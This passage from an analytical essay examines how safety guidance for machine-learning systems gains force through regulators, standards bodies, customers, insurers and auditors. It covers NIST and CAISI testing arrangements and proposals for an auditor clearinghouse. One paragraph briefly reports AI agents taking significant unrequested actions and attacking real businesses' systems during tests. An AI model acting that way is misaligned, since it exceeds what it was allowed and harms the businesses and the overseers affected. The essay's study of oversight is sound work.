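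The trials show that teams can follow the guidance and that it helps them find problems, such as missing requirements and gaps in the data, but that it takes a lot of work. SMIRK needed six organisations and two years for one learned component on an almost empty road. None of the teams built a second version without the guidance, so nobody knows how much of that effort the guidance added, or how many of the problems a careful team would have found anyway.

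For the same reason, the trials don't show that systems built with the guidance fail less often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this about their own process and rely on the common assumption that better development leads to better systems. They say that truly testing effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years, in which researchers help organisations fix the problems they find and then check whether the systems improve.

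A study of this kind could randomly assign development projects either to follow a guideline or to continue with their usual methods, and then count serious failures in service. It would have to be large. Suppose 20% of systems normally have a serious failure in their first year and the guideline would halve that to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

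7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² ≈ 196 systems

or nearly 400 in total. The published trials have covered one or two systems at a time.

The researchers would also need to give both groups the same budget. If the teams with the guideline spent six extra months on testing, their systems might do better only because of the extra time. The other teams might have done as well by spending six more months collecting images. The researchers would also need to count failures the same way for both groups, preferably using people who don't know which systems used the guideline. Otherwise the guideline could look harmful, because teams that monitor their systems carefully will record more failures.

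Researchers could run a smaller experiment first. They could give 40 teams the same pedestrian detection task in a simulator, with the same data and number of hours, and randomly assign half of the teams to use AMLAS. Outsiders would test all 40 detectors under conditions that none of the teams had seen. If error rates typically differ between teams by about two percentage points, the experiment would probably detect an average improvement of 1.8 points or more. The researchers could also check whether each team had predicted where its own detector would fail, which matters for a safety case even when the error rates are the same. A simulator leaves out most of what happens on a real road, so a good result would mainly be a reason to fund the larger study.

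## What force does the guidance have, and how independent is it of industry?

A developer can ignore almost all of this guidance without breaking a law. The guidance gains force when something the developer wants, such as permission to sell a product, depends on following it. This has gone furthest in medicine, where a maker can update a device under an authorised change plan only by following the plan. Elsewhere, most of the arrangements that could give guidance such force were still unfinished in December 2026.

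### Regulators and official standards

An aircraft maker has to show EASA that its systems are safe, but the law leaves much of the method open. EASA can accept a standard as a means of compliance, so makers know in advance that following it will satisfy the agency on the points it covers. A maker can propose another method, but then has to persuade EASA that it is good enough. For ordinary airborne software, the accepted standard is DO-178C, and few makers try another method.

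Machine learning has no equivalent yet. SAE and EUROCAE were aiming to publish ED-324/ARP6983 by 31 December 2026, but EASA and the FAA would still have to accept it, and they could attach conditions. For example, the FAA might want more evidence about the finished model, because it has doubts about the draft's emphasis on process.

How early a regulator gets involved also matters. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a US expert committee, points out that the FAA usually joins an aircraft project early, while the US road safety regulator more often joins near the end of a car's development. Officials who join early can check how developers choose their data, while those who join late can test the finished car but have to take much of its history on trust.

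In the European Union, the AI Act sets general requirements, and a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the detailed technical standards. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when standards bodies write it at the European Commission's request and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can use other methods, but they don't get this presumption of conformity.

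The duties for high-risk systems, which these standards support, don't apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who gets social benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A benefits office could let an AI system decide claims in December 2026 without meeting the high-risk duties, though data protection law would still apply.

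Even when the duties apply, the Act lets the providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those for loans and benefits, do the "conformity assessment" themselves, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes it as external. Outside testers have a clearer role under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it are expected to give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks.

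### Customers, insurers and states

Customers can often act faster than legislators because they can refuse to buy. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, test AI models before agencies use them. GSA had published a draft contract clause that would give the government a right to evaluate suppliers' systems. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, officials could test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose.

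The clause would give officials a lot of power, but suppliers would have little idea what they had to pass. GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about its criteria or whether it would publish the results. Congress has separately ordered the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys, as Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* reports.

Insurers could demand tests too. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, suggests in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that insurers and large customers might make independent audits a condition of doing business. Suppose an audit costs $200,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million claim from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is

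1% × $50 million = $500,000

so the insurer has good reason to insist. If the chance falls only to 1.8%, the saving is $100,000, and the audit doesn't pay for itself within a year. No one has good figures for how much audits reduce failures, so an insurer would be guessing between these cases.

US states have begun to pass laws on AI auditors. In September 2026, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). These laws mainly concern who may audit AI systems. The governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to place evaluators inside the most advanced developers and whether to define an adequate audit.

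Illinois also has an audit law, SB 315. The force of any such law depends heavily on what counts as an audit. If developers can pick the auditor and agree on the questions, they can satisfy the law with an easy test, like the one the crossing camera's supplier could have used.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed an accord at the White House under which they are to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether they do, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

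### Why have companies write the guidance at all?

Companies hold the models, the training data and the records of what went wrong during development. An outsider testing the cab camera can't tell whether the test images were also in its training data without the supplier's help. Engineers at equipment makers know whether an aircraft's computer can run a monitor alongside the model, and what a proposed test would cost. Companies can also ignore a voluntary standard, and may do so if a committee writes it without them. This last reason for involving companies is much weaker when a law requires the tests, because they then have to carry them out.

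The case against industry involvement is that companies have a stake in the result. They can press for requirements so loose that their existing products pass, and choose who tests those products.

Industry involvement doesn't seem to have led to looser requirements. Company experts lead the European aviation group and fill most of AIST's committee, yet the ED-324 draft and AIST's guideline both have more specific data requirements than NIST's TEVV outline, which a government agency wrote. This may be because aircraft makers need a regulator's approval anyway, and a detailed standard makes approval more predictable. That explains AIST's guideline less well, since Japanese companies generally follow it by choice.

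### What two trade groups asked of NIST

Trade groups' comments on the TEVV outline are more direct evidence of what companies want. TechNet (2025) and the US Chamber of Commerce both wrote to NIST on 12 September 2025, the deadline for comments. TechNet praised NIST for not mandating particular methods. On behalf of the Chamber, Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, supported voluntary standards led by industry. But both groups then asked for a fuller document. They wanted NIST to:

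- move adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, from an appendix to the main text
- add exercises in which the attacking and defending teams work together to fix what they find
- say more about agents
- support continuous monitoring after release
- add a scale for the severity of flaws
- cover the origins of a model and its components
- distinguish between tests that confirm known requirements and tests that look for unknown flaws
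- include examples from particular industries

TechNet also wanted more on automated testing and a standard library of metrics. The two letters overlap closely, and both use the unusual term "persona-based red teaming", so it is safer to count them as one opinion.

If NIST agreed to all this, a supplier could no longer run a few accuracy tests and plausibly claim to have followed the standard. The letters are therefore evidence that industry doesn't simply want vague text. But neither group asked for pass marks, testers whom the developer doesn't choose, or a duty to publish results. TechNet described its library as a list from which organisations would select the most appropriate metrics, so a supplier could still choose the one that makes its system look best.

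Opposition to compulsory audits appeared more openly in an earlier US consultation. The footnotes to *Required Evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, cite HRPA, a human resources association that opposed requiring third-party audits in employment for the time being. They also cite a comment from the research group GovAI in favour of requiring such audits for foundation models.

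It is too early to tell what effect the trade groups' letters had, because NIST doesn't seem to have published a full TEVV draft. NIST's plan for a general framework suits TechNet, but it had that plan before TechNet sent its letter.

NIST has worked on some of the requested subjects elsewhere. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's CAISI wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, including monitoring for unexpected activity. But agents had attacked real businesses' systems during tests that year, so the agencies had reason to cover the subject without a trade group's suggestion. Influence would be easier to judge on a point where commenters disagree. For example, if NFHA asks for explicit discrimination tests and companies object,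 a researcher can see whose wording NIST adopts.

### Missing records and testing agreements

Researchers would have more trouble judging who influenced NIST's consortium than who influenced AIST's committee. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that, more than two years after the consortium began, NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Without those records, outsiders can't tell whether companies controlled the work. AIST at least publishes the names and employers of its committee's members, so readers can see who might have had an interest.

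CAISI depends on companies even more directly because developers give it their models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. In February 2025 it authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, to test models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the two would develop the criteria together, and developers could choose whether to share their results with government institutes. Developers could therefore withhold bad results from the government, and Scale AI might have to test its own customers' models.

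In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

The best practical argument for cooperation is that the developer can provide a version of a model that answers questions the public version refuses. If the public version refuses every question about explosives, for example, an outsider will have trouble finding out what information the model can provide about them. But cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the government will see the findings, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

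### CAISI at the end of 2026

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was acting director. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

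CAISI was still publishing guidance. It had released the incident practices in October, and on 24 November NIST asked for comments on CAISI's draft guide to uplift studies. The missing publications seem to be its reports on how safely particular systems performed, which Congress had begun asking about in August. Without them, buyers can't see how the models did, although developers can still read how CAISI thinks they should test. The benefits office has no laboratory of its own, so it would probably find the reports more useful than the guidance.

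Reporting to the White House raises a separate problem, because a testing centre that is independent of companies may still depend on politicians. According to the Associated Press (AP), critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, which would combine political and commercial pressure. Others think a closer connection to the White House could bring CAISI more attention and money. The AP report gives no example of an altered finding, so it gives reason for concern but does not prove interference.

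Private evaluators face pressure too, because the largest companies can limit their access or stop using them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

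### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each of five auditors has an independent 80% chance of finding it. If the developer can hire all five and publish only the report it likes best, the chance that it gets at least one clean report is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If somebody else assigns a single auditor, the chance is 20%. The developer gains this advantage even if all five auditors are honest.

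The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to make these assignments, oversee auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum standards. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. The federation compares it to financial auditing, in which accredited outsiders check a company's accounts.

A developer that expects a bad report can stay out of an opt-in system, so customers, insurers or legislators would have to put developers that stay out at a disadvantage. There may also be too few auditors. Commenters quoted in NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) said there weren't enough people to evaluate AI systems. If only two firms can examine an advanced agent, both will expect to deal with the same developers again, which could weaken their independence even if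 a neutral body assigns the work.

Financial auditing is also a less reassuring model than it seems. Every year, the US audit board (PCAOB) inspects all audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients. It inspects firms with fewer such clients at least once every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection, and a similar requirement at CAISI would be a big improvement. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the board may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms.

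The audit board is politically vulnerable too. A 2025 bill in Congress would have abolished it and moved its functions to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a plan opposed by an investor advisory group (MIAG, 2025). The board survived, but an AI clearinghouse could face the same threat after an unwelcome report. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so it needs to explain how a new federal body would avoid the pressures it describes.

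Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a fund that an independent nonprofit would run with advice from industry and civil society. Such a fund could also assign the assessors, so neutral assignment wouldn't have to depend on a federal agency. Elections would affect the fund less than they would affect an agency, but if companies supplied the money voluntarily, they could withdraw it.

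Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for a market in verification. Government would set safety standards, licensed organisations would compete to verify that systems met them, and companies that opted in would gain a trusted label and more legal certainty. Competition could encourage better methods, but if developers chose their own verifier it could also encourage leniency, unless the government was willing to withdraw licences from organisations that passed dangerous systems.

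The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded laboratory that could recruit from the same pool of people as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. This would do more than a clearinghouse to relieve the shortage of testers. But the laboratory would still depend on public money, and CAISI's small budget suggests it might not get much.

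### The National Academies' case for more than guidance

The National Academies committee studied systems whose failure can injure people, such as cars and aircraft. It found that governments had made real progress on guidance, but that guidance alone cannot meet the strict requirements of such systems. It called for new standards, regulations and test methods. It also called for manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before wide use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents.

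The committee also wants a publicly funded, independent body to publish regular safety analyses, much like car crash test results. Companies would have to report crashes and near misses in which a system misread its surroundings. The body would investigate the causes, and experts would keep changing the test scenarios so that developers couldn't tune a system to known tests. CAISI's October practices also include notifying the government of incidents, but this is voluntary.

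The most practical objection is that standards and regulations are slow to produce, especially when countries try to align them, as the committee acknowledges. The committee also wants general AI standards to fit with those for each industry, so more groups have to agree. One international working group formed in late 2023 to write requirements for AI in safety functions, and the committee still listed the group's specification as a draft in 2025. The committee suggests guidance and supervised trials in the meantime, which would leave companies with mostly voluntary rules for several more years.

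Requiring proof before use can also do harm by delaying systems that would save lives. If a new braking system would prevent 100 deaths a year, a two-year delay could result in 200 deaths. But nobody knows in advance that the system would prevent them, and a faulty one could cause other deaths. This objection to requiring proof is therefore stronger for a system with good evidence from limited use than for one tested only in a simulator.

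A changing exam can also miss many failures. If the independent body has 1,000 driving scenarios, a car would fail 20 of them, and the examiners pick 50 at random, the car has a better than one-in-three chance of passing all 50. Picking 150 scenarios lowers that chance to below 5%, but the exam takes three times as long and still doesn't cover conditions missing from the list. The committee recommends adding highly realistic virtual tests, though the simplified radar and scenery in SMIRK's simulator show that such realism can take a lot of work.

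Incident reports would reveal problems that no examiner had thought of, but they are hard to compare because careful companies will record more of their own near misses. The public body would also need to know how far the cars had driven, since twenty near misses in 10 million kilometres is a much better record than ten in 1 million. The companies usually hold the mileage data.
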